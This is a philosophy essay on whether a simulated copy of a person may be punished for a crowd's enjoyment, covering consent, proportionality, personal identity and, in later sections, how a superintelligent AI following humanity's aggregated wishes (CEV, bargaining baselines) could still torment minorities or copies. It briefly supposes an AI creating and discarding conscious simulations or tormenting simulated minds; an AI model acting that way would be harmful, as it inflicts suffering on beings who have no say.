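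The hardest case for P's defenders is an offender who has done exactly what the organisers want to do. Imagine the head of the firm punished a copy of an innocent person for a paying audience, and the public now wants to see a copy of him punished in the same way. He can hardly complain, but Rosebury points out that an offender's having no complaint doesn't show that we are justified in punishing him, because we still need a reason to do it.

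The crowd's enjoyment could be that reason. Someone might hold that pleasure never justifies hurting people who still have their rights, but that it counts when deciding what to do with those who have lost them. On this view, the enjoyment of 600,000 spectators could decide whether P is punished, but it could not make her liable to a harsher punishment. Retributivists have good grounds to object that if two people commit the same crime and only one is famous enough to draw a crowd, that person would be punished because of their fame.

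The philosopher Rebecca Roache suggests in *The future of punishment* that there might be more vigilante violence if the state never satisfied people's desire for retribution. This is a more respectable reason to consider what the public wants, but it is also the sheriff's reason, and it would apply equally to an innocent person whom the public believed guilty.

### Consenting by breaking the law

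Nino's *A Consensual Theory of Punishment* (1983) requires consent but still allows the state to punish people who object. Nino compares prison with quarantine. If the state locks up a person with leprosy to protect others, he can complain that this is unfair because he has done nothing wrong, and the state can answer by compensating him. It can't do the same for a prisoner, because prison is supposed to be unpleasant and paying him would defeat the purpose. Nino argues that the burden is fair instead because the prisoner accepted it.

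Nino argues that a robber who knows the law consents to losing his legal immunity from punishment, even if he doesn't want to go to prison and is sure he will escape. Similarly, someone who takes a taxi consents to owing the fare, because she gets in voluntarily and knows that owing it is a necessary consequence. She doesn't have to say that she consents or enjoy paying. Consenting in this way is different from just taking a risk. A volunteer soldier knows he may die in battle, but that doesn't make it right to kill him.

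P's open refusal would not help her against this argument. Nino relies on what Imbrisevic, in *Carlos Nino's Conception of Consent in Crime*, calls "direct consent" to the legal consequences of a forbidden act. An open refusal would end tacit consent, but not direct consent. For example, a passenger who says she does not agree to pay, and then takes the taxi anyway, still owes the fare.

Nino argues that a robber can choose freely even though the law threatens him, because threats coerce only the people who give in to them. But he does require that people have an acceptable alternative. If a law punished people whether or not they did something, nobody would have consented to the penalty.

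Consent is also only one of Nino's conditions. The law must be just, the authorities must be legitimate, and the offender must have known what she was doing and what the law was. The penalty may take away only goods she can give up, and it must be necessary and effective in protecting the community from greater harms. How blameworthy she is doesn't matter, just as it doesn't in contracts.

The base case fails these conditions, since P broke no law. If the 600,000 passed one now, it would come too late, and a law that singled her out would be discriminatory. A general law allowing courts to punish copies of convicted torturers in public would be better. In Nino's theory, a majority has real power only here, because it can set the terms that future offenders will accept. But it would still have to show that the penalty prevented greater harms, and being unable to watch a punishment isn't a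 harm that a community needs protection from. An offender may also be able to consent only to her own suffering, not to her copy's.

In *Consent, punishment, and proportionality*, Larry Alexander (1986) objected that consent puts no limit on how severe a penalty can be. If the posted penalty for illegal parking is death, a driver who reads the sign and parks there anyway has apparently accepted death. Nino had already said that hanging motorists to keep traffic moving would be self-defeating, because a death is worse than a traffic jam. Alexander worried that if consent is a complete justification, such comparisons no longer matter.

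Nino (1986) holds that the state must secure people's rights as far as possible, without using some people merely as a means to benefit others. Consent serves to meet the second requirement, so it can't replace the first. That seems a good answer to Alexander, but it leaves the comparison of harms as the only limit on severity. If the threat of a monstrous penalty deterred nearly everyone, courts would hardly ever have to impose it, and the comparison might favour the penalty.

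### Sentences of a thousand years

Finkelstein (2006) offers a firmer limit. She argues that rational people agreeing on a system of punishment would reject any that included the death penalty. They would recognise its value as a deterrent, but they would also have to consider how much worse off they would be if they were subject to it. They would presumably worry even more about a penalty that lasted for centuries.

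Roache's *Enhanced punishment* describes how such a penalty might work. She wrote the post in 2013, when a British court sentenced Daniel Pelka's mother and stepfather to at least thirty years each in prison. They had starved, beaten and murdered the four-year-old boy. Roache considered extending prisoners' lives so that a life sentence would last for hundreds of years. She also considered uploading a criminal's mind to a computer and running it a million times faster than a brain, so that he could serve 1,000 years in eight and a half hours.

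Many readers thought Roache was recommending these punishments, but she later explained that she endorses none of them. She is interested in a problem for retributivists. If punishment should be proportional to the crime, people who torture children deserve something terrible, but rules against inhumane punishment forbid it. Technology might make a sentence more severe without making it inhumane.

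A reader named David replied that whips, racks and branding irons have been available for centuries. We refuse to use them even on torturers, so we have already rejected the idea that a punishment must match the suffering the criminal caused. This reply is strong when the new punishment is more painful, but less decisive when it is only longer, because every day of a thousand-year sentence could be as humane as a day in an ordinary prison.

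More years of punishment are not always worse for the prisoner. Roache notes that many people on death row in the United States appeal for life sentences instead. But the copy in the base case would be better off never existing than suffering as it does, so each additional year of the same treatment harms it further.

Laws usually limit sentences in calendar years, which would be useless in a sped-up simulation. At a million times normal speed, a maximum of thirty years would allow thirty million years of experience. A sensible limit has to count the time the prisoner experiences. If P's crime deserves thirty years, a subjective century is more than three times too long, even if it takes less than an hour to run. This limit stays the same however large the audience grows, unlike a sum of utilities.

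Proportionality still allows very long sentences for some offenders. A retributivist might think that a dictator who murdered a million people deserves thousands of years of punishment. Anyone who finds that sentence monstrous needs a separate principle that limits what we may do even to the worst offenders.

The copying itself may also violate rights that an offender has not forfeited. Roache asks whether a state could surgically remove a phone implanted under a prisoner's skin, and worries that this might lead to other compulsory treatment. Scanning a prisoner's brain to copy her mind would be a much greater intrusion. Roache also doubts that philosophers can ever show that uploading a criminal moves her onto the computer rather than merely copying her.

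If the simulation only copies P, the organisers could make any number of copies. Suppose P's crime deserves thirty years of punishment, and they make ten copies and punish each for ten years. Each copy serves less than thirty years, but together they serve a hundred. If the copies are guilty because each of them is P in the sense that matters, they are all being punished for one crime, and their sentences, plus any time P serves herself, should total no more than thirty years. If they are not guilty, they deserve no punishment.

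A retributivist could answer that each copy is a separate person with all of P's guilt, just as two accomplices may each deserve a full sentence. But each accomplice took part in the crime. If each copy had all of P's guilt, the total deserved suffering would increase every time a technician made another copy, even though P had done nothing more to anyone.

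## Who is harmed when a copy is punished

Whether a copy shares P's guilt depends on what the copy is. It could be a puppet that feels nothing, a new person with P's memories, or P herself, living on in a second place. By stipulation, the copy in the base case suffers, so it is not a puppet, but it could still be either a new person or P.

### A puppet that feels nothing

If the copy feels nothing, its 190,000 units of suffering disappear, leaving only P's loss of 10,000 to weigh against the crowd's enjoyment. The show then has a net utility of 590,000 units, which would still be positive with only 10,001 people enjoying it. P's guilt is irrelevant because a copy that feels nothing can't be punished, just as burning a politician's effigy doesn't punish the politician. Only P has an objection, and it concerns her privacy and dignity rather than anyone's pain.

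The crowd might not accept a puppet, though. In *Utilitarianism For and Against*, Smart imagines a universe whose only conscious being is delighted by his false belief that others exist and are in terrible torment. Smart thinks, against the philosopher G. E. Moore, that this universe is better than an empty one, and also better than one whose only inhabitant has the same false belief and grieves. The sadist is happy, and Smart asks "what harm can he do?" when nobody else exists.

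Smart admits that it is hard not to feel repelled. He compares us to people who got an electric shock whenever they tasted cheese as children and now can't stand cheese. In his view, we have come to dislike sadism itself because sadists in our world nearly always do harm. That may explain the feeling, but people who learnt to hate cruelty this way could still be right to hate it.

If only enjoyment counts, a convincing puppet would do as well as a suffering copy, as would the actor who might fool the crowd. Suppose the organisers announced the trick in advance and offered to make everyone forget the announcement. Spectators who want the copy to suffer would refuse. Smart describes a man who spends his evenings sending a current through the pleasure centres of his brain. He would be perfectly contented once he had started, but most of us are not contented now at the prospect of becoming like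 him. Similarly, the spectators who refuse would enjoy the evening once they had forgotten, but they do not want such an evening. A planner who counts only enjoyment can ignore their refusal. For a planner who counts preferences, the puppet does nothing to satisfy these spectators, even if they never find out, so there is some reason to provide a copy that suffers.

### When does a computation suffer?

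Punishing a simulated copy of someone is harmless only if the copy feels nothing. In *A Simulacrum of Revenge*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre imagines a djinn who thinks death is too light a punishment for a certain man and decides to simulate him suffering over and over. The djinn doesn't know which computation a brain performs, so it simulates the matter in the man's brain, assuming that an accurate enough simulation will perform the same computation.

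To be safe, the djinn uses quantum physics, and works out the man's state one moment at a time with Schrödinger's equation, which describes how quantum states change. This is exhausting, so it finds a shortcut. It rewrites the man's state as a sum of states that each have a definite energy:

ψ(t) = Σ cₙ e^(−iEₙt/ħ) φₙ

Here ψ(t) is the man's state at time t, each φₙ is a state with energy Eₙ, cₙ is a fixed number giving that state's share in the mixture, and ħ is a constant of nature. Only the middle factor changes with time, and it only rotates at a steady rate. Finding the energy states takes an enormous calculation, but afterwards the djinn can compute the man's state at any time without computing the states in between.

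The djinn starts to worry. If it calculates only a tenth of the moments, does the man suffer a tenth as much? Would one moment in which he remembers suffering be enough? The shortcut is mathematically equivalent to the slow method, so the suffering should occur somewhere in it. Perhaps it began when the djinn found the energy states, or even when it chose the starting state, before it had calculated anything. Then the djinn accidentally imagines a starting state in which the man ends up extremely happy, and is alarmed that it may have just given him a wonderful life.

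Aguirre leaves the puzzle unsolved. One plausible answer is that a mind needs a process in which each state causes the next, so the man suffers in the slow version but not in the shortcut, though this means that two calculations with identical results can differ in whether anyone is in agony. The base case assumes an answer when it puts the copy's suffering at 190,000 units. If suffering were proportional to the share of moments calculated, organisers who skipped nine in ten would cut it to 19,000.

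Organisers who aren't sure whether the copy feels anything might take their doubt as permission to punish it. *The Interests of Digital Minds* compares this to a case in which two pest exterminators are about to gas a sealed building when one hears what could be knocking. The other asks whether it might have been the wind and, when the first says it might, tells him to start fumigating.

Multiplying the suffering by its probability misses what is wrong with taking this risk. If the copy has one chance in ten of feeling anything, the expected loss is 19,000 units from the copy and 10,000 from P. Then 29,001 enjoyers are enough to outweigh that loss, compared with 200,001 in the base case, so the organisers' ignorance makes the punishment easier to justify. The exterminators could open the door and look. Nobody knows how to check whether a copy on a computer feels anything, but the organisers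 can avoid the risk by cancelling the show, which nobody needs.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom called the mistreatment of minds inside a computer "mind crime". For example, an AI might predict what people will do by running simulations so detailed that they are conscious, then discard them afterwards. This could harm the simulations even if the AI had no malice and nothing outside the computer changed. Organisers who sincerely want a harmless puppet could also harm a conscious mind by mistake, because it may be impossible to make a puppet plead, bargain and remember exactly as P would without creating a mind.

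### Is the copy P?

If the copy suffers, it matters whether the sufferer is P. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a machine that scans a traveller on Earth, destroys his body and builds an exact replica on Mars. Some people see this as a way of travelling, others as a way of dying. In a later version of the case, a newer scanner leaves the traveller's body intact but damages his heart, so he will die within days while the replica lives on. When the traveller pinches himself, the replica feels nothing. They are two people even though they are exactly alike, as two white billiard balls can be.

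P is also still alive when her copy starts running, so most theories of personal identity imply that the copy is someone else. On physical theories, a person continues to exist as long as enough of her brain does, and a program contains none of P's brain. On psychological theories, she continues through her memories, intentions and character. The copy has all of these, but such theories usually add that a person can have only one successor, because one person can't be identical to two. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, argues that uploading a mind raises no harder questions of identity than moving a person into a new body, which philosophers have long discussed.

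Parfit sums up the psychological view in a formula:

PI = R + U

On Parfit's view, personal identity requires a psychological connection between an earlier person and only one later person. He thinks the connection itself contains nearly everything that matters. He imagines surgeons putting each half of his brain into a different body. Neither of the resulting people is him, but he thinks it would be irrational to dread this as he would dread death, because his relation to each of them contains everything that ordinary survival does. Asking which of them is really him is like asking which of two new parties was the French Socialist Party after it split in 1881.

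So P may have a personal stake in a copy that is strictly someone else. Before the organisers scan her, she has about as much reason to dread what will happen to the copy as to dread her own future pain. She has less reason after the scan. *Does Division Multiply Desert?* (Pummer 2014) holds that two people who come from one division should not care about each other as they would about their own futures, though they might care as siblings do. The organisers could therefore reduce P's stake by scanning her secretly and holding the vote a year later, which is a good reason not to let the force of her objection depend on the date of the scan.

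Some philosophers reject the rule that a person can have only one successor. Walker (2020), in *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature*, argues that theories with this rule are deeply problematic, especially for criminal punishment. It would be odd if a murderer could escape prison by having himself duplicated. Walker distinguishes a type from its tokens, as when two printed volumes are tokens of the same novel. If P and her copy are one person in this sense, her refusal covers the copy, whose pain is part of her own life. She then loses 200,000 units, and a filter on external preferences cannot remove any of that loss.

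Whichever theory is right, the organisers have to apply it consistently. They can't tell the crowd that the copy is really P while telling P that its punishment doesn't concern her. If the copy is a stranger with P's memories, the spectators, who want P herself punished, are a little like Smart's deluded sadist, because P is not being punished, although somebody is in agony.

### Whether guilt passes to a copy

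P's defenders also have to be consistent about whether the copy is P. If they say it is P while she is innocent, so that her refusal covers it, they can't protect it by saying it is someone else once a court has convicted her of torture.

John Locke thought that people are responsible only for what they remember doing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics*, he asked how punishing someone for acts she can't remember would differ from her "being created miserable". The copy remembers P's crime perfectly, so it is guilty by Locke's test. But if the copy is a new person, the organisers have created it miserable for a crime committed before it existed. Memory seems to be the wrong test here. Parfit points out that someone who results from a division can seem to remember, accurately and from the inside, a life that another person lived.

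Parfit thinks it is defensible to hold that only the criminal deserves to suffer for a crime, and also defensible to hold that psychological continuity with the criminal is enough. He is more confident that guilt comes in degrees. He imagines a ninety-year-old Nobel Peace Prize winner who confesses that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl at twenty. The man may deserve no punishment, because so little now connects him with his younger self. If P has changed since her crime, the organisers could do what no court can and model her as she was on the day she committed it. On this view, the copy would be guiltier than she is now.

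Pummer imagines a murderer who kills an old woman for cutting in front of him at the grocery store and then sincerely repents. A drunk driver hits him, and a hospital saves each half of his brain in a new body. If only the left half had survived, the survivor would have deserved the murderer's punishment. It is hard to believe that he escapes it because the right half also survived. Pummer finds it equally implausible that the two should share one sentence, since the luck of one man's survival should not reduce what the other deserves. But if each deserves twenty years, ten rounds of division would leave 1,024 people who deserve a total of 20,480 years for one murder.

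This argument applies less well to P. The two halves of the murderer's brain have equal claims to be him, and nobody divided him on purpose. P still has her whole brain and can serve her own sentence, while the organisers make a copy to have someone else to punish. On a physical theory, the copy would not be P even if she had died. In the base case, P is innocent, so the copy cannot inherit any guilt from her.

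### Leaving out people who do not exist yet

If the copy is a new person, it has a strong complaint of its own. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* quotes two principles from Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. The principles imply that a copy with the same functions and conscious experience as a human being has the same moral status, regardless of what it runs on or how it came into existence.

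But any rule for combining preferences must specify whose preferences and well-being it covers, and the copy does not exist when the 1,000,001 vote. If the rule covers only people who exist then, the 190,000 units are not counted, just as they were not with the puppet, although the pain is now real.

P's 10,000 units remain. But if the copy is a different person from P, P's wish that nobody make or punish it looks like a preference about another person's life. A filter on all external preferences, such as Dworkin's, would remove it.

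| Rule | Crowd | P | Copy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | +600,000 | −10,000 | −190,000 | +400,000 |
| All external preferences left out | 0 | 0 | −190,000 | −190,000 |
| Copy left out | +600,000 | −10,000 | 0 | +590,000 |
| Copy and all external preferences left out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The filter was supposed to stop the crowd's wishes from deciding what happens to P. If the rule also leaves out the copy, nobody has a complaint and the total is zero. Any innocent benefit is then enough for the rule to recommend the punishment, even a popcorn seller's gain of one unit from the evening. If P's objection is only a frustrated wish, Ng's filter gives a worse result, with 600,000 units in favour of the punishment.

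P could reply that the copy contains her private thoughts, so her objection is about her own life. Her 10,000 units would then count again, and under Dworkin's filter the popcorn seller's preference would no longer be enough to license the punishment. But the copy would then be protected from agony only by P's interest in privacy, and it would have no protection if P had agreed.

It is a mistake to leave the copy out when counting who is harmed, even if it does not exist yet. A company that buries poison where it will reach the water supply in thirty years is not excused because the children who will drink it have not been born. Those children will suffer, even though nobody can yet say who they will be.

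Unlike the company, the organisers can reply that the copy exists only because they wanted to punish it, whereas many of the children would have existed anyway. This doesn't help them in the base case, where the copy would be better off never existing. But suppose they also gave it years of simulated pleasure worth 200,000 units. Its life would then be worth 10,000 units overall, and it could not complain that creating it had made it worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. But once the copy exists, the organisers could give it the pleasant years without the torment, and only their own plan stops them. A child's otherwise happy life would not excuse parents who had the child in order to beat it in front of an audience.

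Counting everyone who will ever exist gives the organisers another way to cheat. Shulman and Bostrom note in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that software can quickly and easily make exact copies of itself, given the hardware. Organisers short of spectators could run a million copies of one enthusiast and add a million units of enjoyment. A rule that counted the suffering of new minds, but not their enjoyment as a justification for hurting anyone, could prevent this. A side constraint against making a mind in order to torment it would be simpler.

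### Asking the copy

Nobody can get the copy's consent before it exists. P could consent on its behalf, and if the copy is a continuation of P, she would be agreeing to something like her own future pain. Even then, Parfit holds that we ought to prevent people from doing to their future selves what it would be wrong to do to others. If the copy is a new person, P's consent has no more force than a parent's permission to torture a child.

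P might sign a form telling the organisers to ignore whatever the copy says later. Parfit describes a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that gives the land away and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, telling her that by then he will no longer be the man she married. Parfit thinks she could plausibly believe that her middle-aged husband cannot release her from this promise. But the older man loses only land, while P's form would commit the copy to agony. Parfit also sees some force in the objection that a person can bind only her present self.

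The organisers could ask the copy for consent only by starting the program, which P refused to allow. The copy would presumably refuse too, since it has her mind and remembers refusing. They could alter it until it agreed, but programmed consent would not be evidence of what it would otherwise have chosen. Large alterations would also make it less like the woman the crowd wants to see. If it refused, switching it off might not remedy the wrong, because it might want to go on living.

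### After P's death

Suppose P left a letter forbidding anyone to simulate her, and then died. She will never know that the organisers ignored it, so if only feelings matter, the letter has no weight. Joel Feinberg and George Pitcher each argued in 1984 that events after a person's death can still harm her, and that the victim is the living person she used to be. This doesn't require the punishment to cause anything in the past. A woman's remark at breakfast becomes her last words if she dies before speaking again. Similarly, the punishment makes it true that P, while she was alive, had a wish that would not be fulfilled.

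Death can also make a commitment firmer because, as Parfit notes, nobody can release us from a promise to someone who has died. If a friend promised P never to hand over her diaries, he must keep them from the organisers after her death, however many people want the show. But if a thousand of P's enemies died wanting her punished, anyone who gives weight to her letter must also count their wishes, unless a filter removes those wishes.

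P's death may change who the copy is. If the organisers scanned her as she died and made only one copy, that copy is her only successor. By Parfit's formula it is P, and they have brought her back to life to torment her. If they start a second copy, neither copy is P. But the first copy's pain gives it a complaint on any of these theories, and running another copy surely can't weaken that complaint.

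Current law on digital replicas of real people deals with images and voices, which nobody claims can feel. Denmark's culture minister introduced Bill L 49 on 8 October 2026, and parliament held its first reading on 22 October. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Does Owning Your Own Face Need a Law?*, the bill would generally prohibit publicly sharing realistic digital imitations of an identifiable person's appearance, voice or movements without consent. People could withdraw consent for future publication, protection would last for fifty years after death, and satire would mostly be exempt. The government wants the rules to start in January 2027. Other laws are narrower. TRT World's *Denmark eyes new law to ban AI deepfakes imitating citizens without consent* describes an American law of May 2025 against knowingly publishing intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent. Darik News' *Дания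 въвежда закон за защита на лицата и гласовете на хората* reports that creating an intimate deepfake without consent became a crime in England and Wales in February 2026. Because the Danish bill covers public sharing but not all private creation, it might stop the organisers from broadcasting the punishment but not from running it in private.

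## What an AI that follows humanity's wishes would do to one person

The Danish bill would restrain people, who have to answer to courts. Researchers who expect AI systems far more capable than any person have asked what such a system should do if no court could restrain it. One answer is that it should act on the combined wishes of humanity. P's protection would then depend on how those wishes are combined, and the method might treat her no better than a vote would.

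### From what people want to what they would want

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had matured further together. He called this coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. "Extrapolated" means the AI works out what each person would want after these changes, and "coherent" means it acts only where those wishes agree strongly enough.

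Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A wouldn't help him much. Fred also decides to kill a man named Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. An AI that could inspect Fred's mind would find that his real reason is that he hates Steve. Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to stop hating people one day. If his hatred faded, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's extrapolated volition.

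Harsanyi needed a separate rule to exclude malice, and had to defend that rule. In Yudkowsky's proposal, Fred's malice disappears because Fred himself would disown it, so no designer has to decide that malice is bad. The drawback is that a man who was proud of hating Steve might keep his malice.

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to consider more than how many people share a wish. Agreement counts for more when people feel strongly and have settled views, and for less when their wishes contradict each other, which he calls muddle, or are hard to predict, which he calls spread. A strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one of 60 per cent. The enjoyers in the base case are also 60 per cent of the population, but P is only about 0.0001 per cent. For the objectors to reach 10 per cent, about 100,000 of the indifferent people would have to object strongly too.

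He also thought that preventing something should take less agreement than making it happen, and that the AI should be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That may not be a good reason for the AI to push cheesecake on people today, but it probably is a good reason to stop them from destroying existing cheesecakes.

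This rule should help P. Punishing a copy of one named woman is a very specific outcome, so it would take a lot of agreement, and blocking it would take much less. But Yudkowsky doesn't say how many objections would be enough. If one were enough, any one person could also hold up a vaccination programme. If blocking took even 1 per cent of the population, P would need about 10,000 people to join her.

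She can't rely on the rule anyway, because Yudkowsky changed his mind about it within two days and left both versions in the text. He now saw CEV as only a starting process, which might replace itself with whatever humanity would prefer, and he thought that if objections were too powerful, people could never agree on large improvements to it. He therefore moved the rule to a list of features that people might choose later, and would include it at the start only if it did not hinder such changes.

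### No bill of rights

Christian Rovner, a reader, told Yudkowsky that he was uncomfortable with a process that could coerce individuals. Yudkowsky answered that an AI can learn which rights are inalienable only from people, since nothing else records them. If most extrapolated people don't recognise a right, the AI may not protect it. He refused to write in his own list of rights because he expected to get at least three out of ten wrong. He also thought he should leave out his own commandments because he would not want terrorists who were building an AI to write in theirs.

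That is a good reason to distrust long lists, but P needs only one right. Wrongly banning the torment of copies would deprive the crowd of some shows, while wrongly allowing it would put a copy through agony that nobody could undo. Yudkowsky similarly preferred to start with a collective process because people could later switch to one based on individual wishes but could not switch back.

He did consider appointing a Last Judge, who would look at the predicted outcome and could approve it or stop the AI. This would protect P only if the judge was willing to give up everything else on offer, perhaps including cures for most diseases, for the sake of one person and her copy.

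Yudkowsky also worried about minds that don't exist yet. Suppose only 20 per cent of people would care about fairness even after reflection. The other 80 per cent would not vote to harm themselves, but they might accept a rule that let anyone with a computer create and torture innocent minds, because the rule would not disadvantage any of that 80 per cent. He called this "a real possibility" but decided not to alter CEV to exclude it, because the change might also exclude something sensible.

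P's copy would be one of these minds. The AI would extrapolate only the wishes of people who already exist, so the copy's suffering would matter only if enough of them cared about it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work, defends this limit on the grounds that if we ought to care about other beings, our extrapolated wishes will include caring about them. This would do little to protect the copy if the crowd's extrapolated wishes didn't include caring about it.

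Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, points out that designers have to decide whose values to count, how to measure them and how to combine them. They can't leave these decisions to humanity's combined values, because those values don't exist until the decisions have been made. People can also manipulate the result. If someone killed everybody with rival values, an AI that follows the values of the living would then follow his. In the base case, killing P would remove the only vote against the punishment.

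Arbital suggests a safeguard against a cruel majority. The AI would also extrapolate the project's contributors, who would vote yes or no on humanity's CEV. If they voted no, the AI would extrapolate everyone again, leaving out any part of a person that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power. The contributors would then vote again, and a second no would shut the AI down. But this filter might not exclude someone who is considerate to everybody except P, and some of the contributors might themselves want to watch P being punished.

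CEV could wrong P even if nobody wanted to punish her. Yudkowsky imagined that the AI would extrapolate people using a detailed model of each mind, and P objects to anyone modelling hers. He considered that such a model might itself be a person. Requiring the models not to be conscious would prevent the model of P from suffering, but the AI would still have access to her secrets. The requirement might also bias predictions about individuals or make them less accurate.

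### Do victims mind more than others enjoy?

In *CEV*, an essay criticising the proposal, Tomasik objected that humanity's values include some he wanted no part of, such as the wish to send members of other religions to eternal torture. One reader was not very concerned, because people value the torture of others much less than the victims mind it. Someone else asked what should happen if most people valued the torture of a few. The first reader replied that it would not be okay for the majority to win, but that such cases were unlikely.

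In the base case, the reassurance is true, since the copy minds its punishment 190,000 times as much as any spectator enjoys it. But there are 600,000 spectators, and their combined enjoyment outweighs the copy's suffering. Eternal torture might be bad enough to outweigh the enjoyment of eight billion people, but a terrible week probably isn't. So the reassurance is weakest for the more limited punishments that a crowd is most likely to want.

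### A parliament of delegates

A minority would have more protection if people could bargain. Arbital's 2016 entry suggests doing this through an imaginary parliament, which Nick Bostrom proposed in 2009 for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. The entry replaces Bostrom's delegates for moral theories with delegates for the people whose wishes the AI extrapolates. Toby Newberry and Toby Ord described Bostrom's idea more fully in 2021.

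Under the random-dictator baseline, the delegates must negotiate as if one vote, drawn at random, would settle the matter, although nobody will actually draw one. This gives a majority a reason to compromise, since a minority it ignored might win the draw. A delegate can also use most of her influence on the issue she cares about most. According to Arbital, a small group of animal-rights activists could probably prevent cruelty to animals this way, because few people would gain much from the cruelty.

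P is in a weaker position than the animals, which have many defenders in the parliament. Her delegate has one vote in 1,000,001. If that delegate votes against the punishment instead of for it, each enjoyer loses only about a millionth of a unit in expectation.

*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, which Thomas Cederborg posted in 2023, argues that the random-dictator baseline also gives enormous power to people who hate everyone else. He imagines a few fanatics who sincerely believe that all other people are heretics and deserve the worst punishment possible. Suppose they make up 0.1 per cent of the delegates. Everyone else values an ordinary future at 0, the maximum punishment at −1,000,000,000 and a lesser punishment at −100,000. Without a deal, the fanatics will vote for the maximum punishment, and the others must act as if there were a 1 in 1,000 chance of drawing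 one of those votes:

0.001 × (−1,000,000,000) = −1,000,000

Agreeing to the lesser punishment costs them only 100,000, so their delegates vote for it.

The fanatics must also prefer the deal, and they will if they value the lesser punishment at more than a thousandth of the maximum one. That is plausible if they mainly care that heretics suffer at all. If they cared only about the total amount of suffering, they would insist on a punishment ten times worse, which is also the most the others would accept.

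The heretics have 99.9 per cent of the votes and could choose an ordinary future, but the rule makes them accept a real punishment to avoid an imaginary lottery. In Cederborg's illustration of the lesser punishment, the AI creates 10^15 simulated minds for each heretic, designed so that this person will care about them as much as possible, and makes them suffer for 10^15 subjective years. The delegates agree to this because a clever enough AI could think of something far worse.

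Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note he added to the Arbital entry in 2023. He imagines that 1 per cent of people want to create Hell for everyone else, and that Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. If Heaven is worth 1 unit, refusing to deal has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 for each of the others, so they would be slightly better off accepting a future worth 0. He calls this "more-than-sufficient reason not to start from random-dictator as a negotiation baseline". He adds that anyone who can't reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, is not smart enough to implement CEV.

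The same baseline would protect P if she were crueller. Suppose she sincerely wanted the AI to torment all the enjoyers, at a loss of 2,000,000 units each. Each enjoyer's expected loss from her single vote would then be about 2 units, twice what they would gain from the show. Their delegates would offer to cancel the show, and she would presumably accept. But P only wants people to leave her alone, so she has nothing to threaten them with. She couldn't bluff, because the delegates represent what people really want.

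### Could P buy off the crowd?

P could offer the enjoyers something instead of threatening them. To win over all 600,000, she would have to give each one something worth more than 1 unit. Stopping the punishment is worth 10,000 units to her, or 200,000 if she counts the copy's loss as her own. If she lost a unit for every unit she gave away, she could give each enjoyer at most a sixtieth of a unit without ending up worse off, or a third of a unit if she counts the copy's loss.

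Under majority rule, she would not need everyone's vote. The 400,000 indifferent people might vote with her in return for almost nothing. If 100,000 of the enjoyers also changed sides, she would win by 500,001 votes to 500,000. This would cost a little over 100,000 units, which she could afford if the copy's suffering counts as hers. But the enjoyers could outbid her, since the show is worth 600,000 units to them, three times as much as stopping it is worth to her. A crowd that size would struggle to organise a joint bid, but an AI bargaining for all of them could easily make one.

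P would do better to offer something that takes her the same effort however many people enjoy it. If she were a singer, she could offer a concert worth 1.1 units to each person, on condition that nobody punished her copy. But organisers who can copy P could also make the copy sing. Even if the deal worked, she would be performing to stop people from tormenting a copy of her. Being better off with the deal wouldn't make it fair, just as a robbery isn't fair because the victim is better off handing over her purse than getting hurt.

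### United majorities and single-minded voters

If the builders drop the random-dictator baseline, the fanatics lose their power but P is still outnumbered. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, which Cederborg posted in January 2025, considers rules that satisfy the Condorcet criterion, meaning that they choose any option that would beat every other in a one-on-one vote. Suppose 51 per cent of people agree about everything and think it would be slightly nice if the AI hurt the other 49 per cent as much as possible. Their favourite outcome beats every rival by 51 to 49, so the AI must choose it. Letting people vote on lotteries over outcomes doesn't help, because the majority will choose a lottery in which its favourite is certain.

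In ordinary politics, a majority with such a mild preference would probably leave the minority alone, because persecution takes effort and resources and might start a civil war. Cederborg argues that a powerful AI would remove both deterrents, and that a majority certain of winning has no reason to compromise. P is in this position even without an AI. One person can't start a civil war, so only a hostile majority's scruples and laws ever protected her from it.

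The obvious remedy is to take account of how strongly people feel, but that requires a common unit for comparing different people's utilities, and Arrow thought such comparisons were meaningless. One way to create a unit is to rescale each person's utilities so that they have the same variance, or spread around that person's average. The AI then adds up the rescaled utilities.

With only two options, this is no better for P than a vote, because everyone who isn't indifferent ends up with the same gap between the two options. P's 10,000 units count the same as an enjoyer's 1, and she loses by 600,000 to 1 again.

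With a huge number of options, one unusual person can outvote everybody else. Cederborg imagines Bob, who finds exactly one option acceptable and thinks all the others are equally worthless. If there are n options, give Bob's favourite a utility of 1 and the others 0. His average is 1/n and his variance is (n − 1)/n². To make the variance 1, the AI divides his utilities by its square root. The gap between his favourite and everything else becomes

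n / √(n − 1)

which is very close to √n when n is large. By contrast, someone who likes half of the options and dislikes the other half, all to the same degree, has a gap of 2 however many options there are.

Suppose eight billion people like that all dislike Bob's favourite. Together they can put at most 16 billion units against it, so Bob wins once √n exceeds 16 billion, which takes about 2.6 × 10^20 options. An AI could have that many options if it were choosing which AI should succeed it. Cederborg mentions designs that give each person's delegate anywhere from 0 to 10^20 votes, and with only two people there are about 10^40 such designs. Most people's utilities don't have a peak like Bob's, because anyone who wants a pleasant world would be nearly as happy with countless slightly different ones.

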